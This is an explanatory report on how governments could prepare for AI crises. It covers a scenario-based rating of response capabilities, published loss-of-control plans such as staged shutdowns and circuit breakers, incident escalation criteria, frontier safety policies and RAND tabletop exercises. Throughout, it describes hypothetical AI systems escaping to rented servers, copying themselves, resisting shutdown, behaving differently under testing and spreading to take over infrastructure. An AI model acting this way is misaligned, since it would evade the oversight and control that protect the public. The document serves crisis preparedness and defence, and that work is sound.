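Britain deliberately combines scenario-specific plans with general response capacity. The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) says that departments plan for every risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It adds that they also need systems and tools that work for all risks, because officials cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold. The Cabinet Office checks these systems and tools through the National Capabilities Assessment.

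The 2026 assessment compared each of 23 response capabilities with what the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios would require. According to the UK Government (2026), it was the first to have a red team, a group that challenges the assessors' conclusions. The assessment is internal, and the government says publicly only that it is addressing the "systemic findings", so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities are weak.

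AI does not fit this system well. British officials class it as a chronic risk, which weakens a country over years and which governments handle mainly through policy, rather than an acute risk, which may need an emergency response. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the National Capabilities Assessment is the only existing way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI crisis, and that no named body is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require.

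Two of the people in charge of the system gave evidence to Parliament's National Resilience Committee in July 2026, one stressing adaptability and the other planning (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The security minister, Angela Eagle, said that every crisis is different and that the government needs structures that can adapt quickly. Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office director, said that strong central plans help the government make better use of local people. During COVID-19, he said, the centre was so absorbed in working out what to do that it gave little thought to empowering anyone else. Both were defending arrangements they run, but Hargreaves gives a practical reason to think that plans make general capacity more useful, since officials who have already settled their own part have time to help others.

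### How the ratings work

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat and, for each one, three features that could go either way.

| Threat class | Features that vary between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether few or many actors have the AI capability; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has already been improving itself |
| Power concentration | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority to use the AI this way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
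| AI and biology | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority; whether few or many have the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether few or many have the capability; whether the AI acts without human approval |

Three two-way features give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another. The team chose scenarios for variety and ignored likelihood, so that no single worry would fill most of the library as terrorism had filled the American one. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the most severe.

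Each capability pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "compute" (the computers that AI models run on). For every pair in every scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions and give two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government put it to use in time without having prepared for it?
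- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
- **Effectiveness (E):** from 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities (X):** the side effects of using it, from 1, money and effort only, to 3, harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the crisis.

Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 if the damage is national, 2 if it is a global catastrophe and 3 if it is existential, which roughly means that humanity might not survive or recover.

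The team does not add these ratings into one score. It counts the scenarios in which a capability passes a set of conditions, and the conditions depend on what the government wants. For a government looking for no-regret measures, the count is

|{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

which is the number of scenarios s in which the capability is applicable, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. For a government buying insurance against disaster, it is

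|{s : N ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S ≥ 2}|

or the number of global or existential catastrophes in which the capability is at least partly effective and has no substitute. In the results, the team uses a stricter version that counts only existential scenarios (S = 3). There are three more rules. "Decisive-only" requires E = 3 and no severe side effects, "do-no-harm" requires E ≥ 2 and X = 1, and the last requires only that the capability be necessary and at least partly effective. Dividing each count by the number of scenarios gives a share between 0 and 1.

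### One capability in one scenario

The model that escapes to rented servers is used here as an example, with invented ratings. Raters first decide that "contain × compute", the capability being rated, means ordering the cloud company to switch off the servers in this scenario. They then divide the scenario into points in time. Suppose the model copies itself on Monday, its developer notices and tells the government on Tuesday, and the model starts spreading to private computers on Friday.

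At each point the raters consider whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government with this power would know that it should use it, and whether the order would reach its target. On Monday the need exists but the government doesn't know about it. All three conditions hold on Tuesday, so the raters judge the order as if officials had issued it then. The order is applicable (A = 1) and would end the crisis (E = 3). It is necessary (N = 1) because nobody else can make the company switch off its machines, though this rating would change if a phone call could persuade the company. Other customers would lose their service for a few days, which is more than a cost to the government but much less than lasting harm (X = 2).

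For deployability, the raters judge whether a government could use the capability by Thursday, the last point before delay makes the outcome worse. A government with no draft order, no contact at the company and no clear legal power probably could not, so D = 0. If the scenario has a severity of 2, the capability adds one to both the no-regret count and the insurance count, and the government has to build it in advance.

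If the model instead goes straight to private computers on Monday, the order's effectiveness falls to 1 and the capability is no longer included in either count. A capability can therefore depend on the details of a crisis as much as a written procedure does. Rating it in 28 scenarios shows planners how often that happens, which a single scenario would not.

To make capabilities easier to compare, the raters also assume that the government lacks whatever would normally come before the capability being rated, such as its own means of detecting an escaped model, and has whatever comes after it. So in the example, the government hears nothing until the developer calls.

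### What the pilot found

Among the 13 capabilities rated so far, institutional mobilisation (broadly, getting government bodies to act) and joint international action ranked highest under nearly every rule. Both are close to the general end of the scale. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds, a government could start work before its officials agree on how much risk to accept or which scenarios are likely.

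Some of that agreement arises because four of the five rules set the same minimum for effectiveness (E ≥ 2). The fifth, Decisive-only, sets a higher minimum, which changes the order completely. Mobilisation falls to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28. Containing a deployed model rises to 0.32, or about nine scenarios in 28, and comes first. In the team's judgement, mobilising the government helps in most crises but is almost never decisive, while cutting off a deployed model is needed less often but is more likely to be decisive.

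Counting the scenarios in which a capability helps also favours breadth, because a measure that helps a little scores as highly as one that helps a lot. The percentages from the earlier example of the engineers and the procedure illustrate this. If all 28 scenarios are equally likely and equally damaging, a capability that cuts losses by 20% in every scenario saves 20% on average, while one that cuts losses by 60% in nine scenarios and does nothing in the rest saves 19%. The two are worth almost the same, but under the no-regret rule they would score 28 and 9. Containment also does far better than a procedure for a single scenario would, because a power to act on one kind of target can be decisive in crises that begin in quite different ways.

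To see what preparing for existential scenarios would add, the team took the capabilities those scenarios require and removed the ones already needed in global catastrophes. This left only the containment of compute, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. However, containing a deployed model was decisive in about nine scenarios, and the team classed only seven as existential, so it must also matter in some crises that are not existential. This mismatch may be because the team had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios.

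The pilot's most worrying result was that, in some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged up to 12 of the 13 capabilities to be at least partly effective and to have no substitute. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of them may in effect have nothing. Even a full set would be fragile, because if each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. If they are right, the rankings are also a poor guide to spending, since a government that bought only the top three capabilities would still fail in such a scenario. But the raters may have answered "yes" too readily, which is hard to rule out with at most two ratings for each capability.

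Far fewer capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios. In one power-concentration scenario, about a race to build AGI, none were. The team takes this to mean that either its list has a gap or emergency response is not the right way to address the problem.

In the ratings, the gap between the capabilities a scenario required and what a competent government could improvise in time was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. Each class of scenario required a similarly broad range of capabilities, but governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, and they have nothing comparable for an AI system that no longer obeys its operators. This suggests that governments with little time to prepare should prepare first for loss of control and power concentration, unless biological and cyber crises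 are much more likely.

Scenarios within a class differed from one another about as much as the classes differed from each other. A single contingency plan for "loss of control" would therefore suit some loss-of-control scenarios badly, and planners would do better to organise plans around features such as how widely the capability has spread.

The team's practical advice starts with coordination. Governments should choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and check which AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators they could call on. Both steps cost little. Choosing a lead for each class is a small piece of scenario-specific planning, so even coordination, the most general item in the ranking, depends on someone having thought about particular crises.

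### How far to trust the ranking

Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative, with good reason. A capability that comes first among 13 might come tenth among 65. They also did the ratings themselves, using scenarios they had built. They gave their reasons before their scores, which helps, but no government has ever had to contain an escaped model, so ratings of what would work or what officials could improvise are informed guesses.

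The choice of scenarios can substantially change a capability's score. The team gave the scenarios no weights because weights would bring back the predictions it wanted to avoid. But counting each scenario once is itself a weighting, set by whoever compiles the library. If officials applied a simple count to the American scenarios, a capability useful only against terrorism would score 12 out of 15, or 80%, and one useful only in natural disasters would score 20%, whatever the real danger from either. The AI library is better balanced but has the same weakness. A capability that helps in all eight of one class's scenarios and nowhere else would score 8 out of 28, or 29%. If the team added a fifth class of eight scenarios in which it did not help, its score would drop to 22% even if the real dangers stayed the same.

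The team's preference for severe scenarios also skews the results. The team compared the library with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030, and every scenario could occur in at least two of them. But the library fits the world of rapid AI progress much better than the one called "Slow Burn", in which most of the scenarios could not occur. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason to pay for capabilities on the list that are useful only in an AI crisis.

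The no-regret rule also overlooks some of the harm a capability could do. Raters leave the side effects blank when a scenario creates no need for the capability, and the rule ignores cases with severe side effects instead of subtracting them. A standing power to shut down any computer system could therefore score well even if officials might abuse it in every scenario where it isn't needed. A cautious planner would most want side effects rated in those scenarios.

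Finally, the ratings leave out the cost of building each capability. Davis thought there was no rigorous way to trade missions off against one another, but he still included costs when he compared options. In an illustration with made-up figures, he compared six ways to improve American forces. Support for independent brigades had the highest effectiveness score. A package of small bombs tied for the lowest, but it was so cheap that it came first in effectiveness per dollar. A standing headquarters for joint operations, which was also cheap, came second. The bombs are a specific tool and the headquarters is general capacity, but Davis expected both to rank high even if many of the assumptions changed.

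### What a full study would need

Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios involves 1,820 combinations and, with up to five ratings for each, as many as 9,100 ratings. At ten minutes per combination, one person would need about 300 hours, and a useful study needs several people for each combination. Mengesha and colleagues propose dividing the combinations among raters, with enough overlap to show how far they agree. Some experts would also argue in words for or against a capability, and others would turn those arguments into scores, so that disagreements reflect judgement rather than different uses of the scale. The team has tried using language models for some of the scoring, but researchers would first have to check the models' ratings against those of experts.

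Adding more raters would not correct for a skewed set of scenarios. To check for skew, a separate team would have to build its own set, preferably with different classes and features, and see whether the same capabilities ranked highest. The analysts could also try many different weightings and report which rankings hold, much as robust decision making tests a strategy in many futures. Capabilities that stay near the top throughout would be safer investments than those whose ranking depends on one team's view of the danger.

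The ratings are for a generically competent government, so each country would have to find out which capabilities it already has. A government with large data centres on its own territory can cut off computing power more easily than one whose companies rent it abroad. Each capability would also need a cost estimate and a lead time, and someone would have to update the library when agreed signposts appeared, or it would go out of date as the American scenarios did. The team deliberately left out triggers, so a government can use the results to decide what to have ready, but not when to start building the capabilities it has put off.

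Nobody has rated contingency plans, which is the largest omission for someone choosing between them and general capacity. The method compares 65 capabilities with one another, and none of them is a written procedure. Researchers could add some procedures as extra rows, each with the same budget as a general investment, and rate them in scenarios that the procedures' writers had not seen. That would show how quickly a plan loses its value as the crisis departs from the one it describes. The break-even calculation currently relies on an assumed value for this rate.

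## What published AI crisis plans contain

Nobody has tested the published plans for AI crises against scenarios that their writers had not seen, but the contents give some idea of how the plans would fare. Most have appeared since mid-2025, and most deal with loss of control or serious AI incidents in general. Few are full contingency plans, because they seldom name the office that would carry out each action. They are closer to lists of what governments and companies should have ready. The table arranges their main elements from least to most dependent on a particular scenario.

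| Element | Who would provide it | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Secure supplies of food, medicine and power | Governments | Something has interrupted supplies, whether or not AI caused it |
| Incident reports and protected channels for company staff | AI companies and regulators | Someone inside a company notices the problem |
| Emergency powers over AI companies | Legislatures | A company can still do something about the problem |
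| Criteria for escalating an incident | Governments, jointly | The crisis is a distinct event and AI is an identifiable cause |
| Safeguards tied to what a model can do | AI companies | Tests reveal the dangerous ability before it does harm |
| Automatic cut-offs | Operators and regulators | AI systems are failing fast but not working against the people in charge |
| Staged shutdowns | Governments | An AI system is resisting control but still depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach |

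### Reports, channels and powers

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that governments agree on what counts as loss of control and how to recognise it, track large computing resources, consider requiring companies to report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. It recommends that AI developers decide in advance when to escalate an incident, rehearse doing so, and prepare quick and flexible containment measures. It also calls on both to coordinate better with the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

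If criminals used a perfectly obedient model to carry out a cyberattack, about seven of the twelve recommendations would still help, including the reporting rules, the rehearsals and better protection for model weights (the files that make up a trained model). The other five, such as research on containment, mostly apply only when an AI system has escaped control. As with GAO's count of the American capabilities, broad wording makes this count look better than it is. Advice to set up an escalation procedure, for example, suits any emergency because it doesn't specify who calls whom. Somani and colleagues found the same lack of detail in companies' safety frameworks, which set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response.

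RAND followed this in October 2025 with *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*, by Boudreaux and colleagues. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes it as an initial outline focused on the institutions and governance a response would need. Much of that is probably general response capacity, although Boudreaux and colleagues justify it only as preparation for loss of control.

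The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more concerned with legal authority. Its September 2025 report warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary promises from companies. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre wants Parliament to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would join regular tests of the country's readiness.

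Like the draft shutdown order described earlier, these powers specify an action but not the cause of the emergency. Ministers could use them against a model that helps terrorists or one that has copied itself, provided a company still controls it. They would be of little use against a model that its developer has already released for anyone to download.

Such powers also take a long time to establish. A year after the Centre's report, ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. In the United States, two members of Congress responded to hacks by rogue AI agents by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off dangerous accounts. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security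 could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) in *"AI Kill Switch Act" Proposed in Response to Hacks by Rogue Models*.

China added AI to its general system for handling emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025), officials have used these phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to companies offering generative AI. Under them, companies should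 prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when an incident occurs, and review their response afterwards.

The guidelines have four levels of severity. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, the 2024 draft based the level on the harm to operations and data, the business losses and the harm to society. An official can therefore grade an incident before anyone knows its cause. But the four phases give officials little guidance on what to do in a catastrophe, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. The researchers' own proposals are mostly for the first two phases. They say they are more interested in the equivalent of fire-resistant building codes than of fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest suspending access to dangerous models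 and withdrawing the computing power that an escaped model would need.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on emergency response. Its criteria include whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have arrangements to coordinate, and whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. A government could meet all three, and look well prepared, with only a general framework or a plan for a different crisis from the one that occurs.

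### Deciding what counts as an emergency

A reporting channel helps only if someone recognises which reports matter. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination ("escalate"), calls for information sharing or other support ("alert"), or needs no international response ("discard"). It applies them to ten real incidents.

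An assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: an AI helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leaving the developer's systems, and a developer losing control of its model. For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause, rates the harm, and considers whether it could spread across borders or become permanent. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

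The immediate triggers copy a World Health Organization rule that requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. By contrast, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, treats a model's weights leaving the developer's systems as a critical safety incident only once this has led to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues object that the developer can see the weights leave but usually cannot see the harm that follows elsewhere, so it may never learn that it has to report.

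The assessors rated five of the ten incidents "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, because it was a single severe event with a clear role for AI. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no single conversation would count as an international emergency. The assessors escalated the case by treating all the conversations as one incident. Even then, the harm did not reach the required level in any one category on scales with numerical definitions, so the result depended on their judgement. For problems like this, they recommend tracking the normal rate and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

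A definition can also exclude incidents that involve a failure of general capacity. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this incident because AI did not cause the attack, but nearly every plan assumes that companies will pass such warnings to the authorities.

Gomez and colleagues both designed and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. But the criteria are useful in a wide range of crises because they leave out whether anyone intended the harm. Gomez and colleagues made this choice because responders can rarely tell at the start.

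### Containing an AI system

Gruetzemacher's plan for catastrophic loss of control depends on a classification of incidents very close to what Gomez and colleagues left out. He separates incidents in which regaining control would be impossible from those in which it would be extremely costly, and only the second kind can have a response plan. He divides the second kind into accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise them, or people have come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

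For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs similar to trading halts on a stock exchange. They slow or disconnect the systems while people investigate, and then service resumes. For an adversarial system, he recommends shutdowns in stages, each authorised by more senior officials than the last. The first stage is limited to a single data centre, the second disrupts networks or larger amounts of computing, and the third cuts off power and other critical infrastructure. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because lifting it too soon could put them back where they started.

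The third stage could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a rough rule that a government should move up a stage only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the next stage would do. This helps officials judge whether a response is proportionate, but they would have to estimate both amounts of damage during the crisis.

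This is the most scenario-dependent part of any of the plans because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that responders know whether the system is working against them. If they mistake an adversarial system for an accident, they may reset it and let it carry on, and if they make the opposite mistake, they may prolong a ruinous shutdown for no reason. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and lists distinguishing accidents from adversarial systems among its unsolved practical problems. The second-stage measures also assume that the system runs on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which he says planners must check. The procedure for a model on rented servers had the same weakness.

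His paper also contains the most general recommendation in any of these documents, that governments strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power in advance, because leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that might starve people. These preparations would help equally after a solar storm or a war. He considers them politically easier than slowing AI development, but notes that no country has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. He also expects them to deter AI systems from attempting a takeover, but this is speculation about how a future system would weigh its chances.

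Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant new regulation, only the developers could probably stop an adversarial incident at the first stage. He recommends that they write their own response plans and build internal circuit breakers. He suggests that governments start with circuit breakers, which are politically easy to adopt because stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear plants already use them. Preparing the staged shutdowns would require authorisation at the national security level.

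### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House's proposals of March 2026 fall between general capacity and detailed plans. The institute wants governments to draft international agreements in modules before a crisis, so that negotiators can pick the parts that match what has happened. It says governments have to settle the core of each draft beforehand, including its scope, main obligations and broad approach to enforcement, but should be able to adapt the details quickly and amend them later. It also wants them to rely on existing enforcement arrangements where possible.

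Alongside the drafts, governments would build general response capacity. They would set up back-channels between decision-makers, modeled on the Moscow-Washington hotline created after the Cuban missile crisis. Technical experts in different countries would keep in regular contact, and allied AI safety institutes would form rapid-response teams. Some arrangements would not need a treaty. For instance, the Financial Stability Board already coordinates responses to financial crises and could extend its arrangements to a shock caused by AI. Each country would also prepare emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions, with judicial limits and transparency rules to prevent abuse.

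Much of the support for this comes from three past crises. Chatham House attributes the relatively effective response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to agencies and laws that already existed. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. The attack supports the case for technical networks more than for drafts. Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. But some hospital trusts had shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough. During COVID-19, by contrast, the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate governments. Three cases chosen for their differences cannot establish a rule, but they fit the institute's view that crises mostly activate what is already there, as does the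 US government's use of export controls against two AI models in June 2026.

The main example of a draft written in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a full draft years before there was enough political support to adopt it. According to Chatham House, the draft made agreement faster once that support came.

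Kigali is good evidence that a draft can wait for political support, but it is poor evidence that a draft would fit a sudden crisis. The negotiators knew which chemicals were involved, had years to revise the text and explore one another's positions informally, and were amending an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol. In an AI crisis, political support might arrive within days, while officials were still finding out what had happened, and the draft would have to fit facts that its drafters did not know.

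The example supports the advice to rely on existing institutions, perhaps more strongly than Chatham House suggests, because institutions built for one problem were able to deal with another. The Montreal Protocol's original purpose was to protect the ozone layer, and Chatham House describes the Kigali Amendment as an agreement to do the same. But HFCs do very little damage to ozone, and countries are phasing them down mainly because they warm the climate.

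Modules should lose less of their value than a complete treaty when a crisis differs from the expected one, though some will fit more crises than others. In the earlier worked example, a loose plan that cut losses by 35% had to fit half of all AI crises to beat the engineers. A module under which governments notify each other of serious incidents might fit that many. A module for switching off data centres in several countries at once probably would not, so planners would have to justify it by the severity of the few crises that need it.

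### If-then commitments

AI companies have developed their own form of contingency plan, called the if-then commitment. According to Zhang and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky gave it a general form in 2024: if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. The trigger is the model reaching a capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

Karnofsky argued that such commitments let people prepare for catastrophe without agreeing on whether it is near. Someone who thinks dangerous models are twenty years away loses little by promising safeguards for them. The company must pay for regular tests, but it pays for the safeguards only if a model reaches the threshold. Planners therefore don't need to estimate the probability that the break-even calculation requires.

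Frontier safety policies set out a company's risk thresholds, its tests, and the measures it commits to taking in response. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish such policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy.

The "if" half of these commitments is specific to a scenario, because it covers dangers that someone has foreseen and knows how to test for. Zhang and colleagues concede that the policies may do less against the most novel threats. The tests can also fail, since models may behave differently when tested, as Somani and colleagues warn. The "then" half is often more general. For example, better security for a model's weights protects them from both foreign spies and a model trying to copy itself, whichever danger triggered the response.

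*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that frontier AI safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Mengesha attributes this to incentives, since whoever invests in coordination bears the cost while everyone shares the benefits. The paper proposes advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent venues for coordination, modeled on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness.

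### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

A plan with a trigger must also stay in force until a model reaches that trigger. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, having developed it with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By 2025 the policy's thresholds covered AI that can help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that can carry out AI research on its own. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

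In May 2025, Anthropic activated one of its stricter sets of safeguards when it launched Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. It tightened the security of the model's weights and made the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. The case shows that a trigger can work on uncertain evidence if the plan's owner treats doubt as sufficient reason to act, but these measures cost much less than a pause would have.

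Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, and made any slowdown depend on its rivals. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. A developer that stops alone takes all the losses from stopping, and the world may be no safer if its competitors carry on. The original commitment therefore relied on an assumption about other companies that Anthropic no longer believed.

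METR's policy director called the change more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He warned that without binary thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never reach a point where anyone has to act. A pause by one company may achieve little, but removing the trigger may still make it easier for every company to continue, so the two positions are compatible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should put such requirements into law. That would address rivalry within a country, but not between countries.

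## Simulated crises and training experiments

Planners have to guess what officials will want in a crisis. Officials learn some of this for themselves in tabletop exercises, where participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of these exercises on advanced AI.

Simulated crises were used to study other subjects before AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the organisation had already used them to study nuclear proliferation. In the first half of 1995 it ran an exercise on information warfare six times, refining its ideas each time. The scenario was a war around the year 2000 in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. That war never took place, so anything useful the participants learned could only have helped in a different crisis.

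### An attack nobody can attribute

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. RAND set the scenario only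 12 to 18 months ahead, so the participants had to rely on roughly the institutions and defences that existed in 2025.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the last run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The results are therefore at least as much evidence of how policy analysts would handle such a crisis as of how a cabinet would.

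Participants' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, so delay in identifying the attacker could make the response harsher.

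Some invented figures, like those in the earlier example of the engineers and the procedure, illustrate how much attribution can matter. Suppose that China, terrorists and a rogue AI are equally likely culprits and that the government has a plan for each. The right plan cuts losses by 60%, while a wrong one makes them 10% worse. Choosing a plan at random cuts losses by about 13% on average, less than the 20% that the engineers save in any crisis. If analysts identify the attacker correctly four times out of five, the average saving rises to 46%. To beat the engineers' 20%, the analysts must be right at least 43% of the time. They must also finish before officials commit to a plan, and in the exercise, identifying the attacker took a week.

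Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, meaning ones they could take whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All three suit any attacker, but a measure that does so can still cause serious harm. For example, isolating a data centre that turns out not to have been compromised could cut off a hospital or a bank. The third measure is a contingency plan that remains usable if responders misidentify the attacker, because it specifies which machines to disable regardless of who controls them.

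### What the participants asked for

All four groups wanted to shut down particular systems instead of everything at once, but they doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and which were most vulnerable, and they would have to work at short notice with the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since software switches might be compromised too.

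Participants also had no list of which infrastructure to protect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. That list was not designed for a robot insurgency and was too coarse for deciding what to unplug, but it gave them a starting point.

They mainly asked for fast analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed response plan written beforehand. The plan would cover finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities that such a plan would require. They also noted that most people with the skills to do the analysis work for private companies, so the government might have to arrange to borrow them.

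All four groups also wanted a back channel to China, backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care, and some way to attack the AI agents. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

Most of the proposed responses depended on working telecommunications. Only one of the four groups pointed out that agents which had spread so far would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure way to communicate. A government that had held only one exercise could easily have missed this problem.

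Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Officials could have most of that debate years in advance, because it depends little on who the attacker is.

### Requests that recur

RAND has used the same method with other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already achieved AGI and asks the US government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic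 caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

RAND's European branch ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals exploit a model called FlowGPT to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

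| Scenario | Runs | Requests useful in many AI crises | Requests closer to the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Fast analysis of AI models; back channel to China; secure communications | Targeted shutdown of robots and vehicles; ways to attack a rogue AI |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Government expertise to check technical claims; a framework for working with AI companies | Assessing whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead |
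| Viral Uplift | 10 | More intelligence and counterintelligence; monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| FlowGPT | 3 | Independent testing of models; information from developers; agreed thresholds for a crisis | Reviews of national cyberdefences |

The clearest recurring request was for a government that can judge AI systems without relying on their developers. It came up in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European sessions, as did closer arrangements with the companies. Participants in Two Moonshots had to decide whether to believe the American company's claim while the company was asking for help. The European officials depended on the FlowGPT developer's possibly biased account of its model's risks, and suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

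In all of these scenarios, the response depended on a diagnosis that participants struggled to make. In Two Moonshots, the choice between speeding up American development and seeking an understanding with China depended partly on how large and lasting an advantage the first AGI would bring. In Viral Uplift, participants had to decide whether AI merely strengthened familiar biological threats or changed them altogether. The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem.

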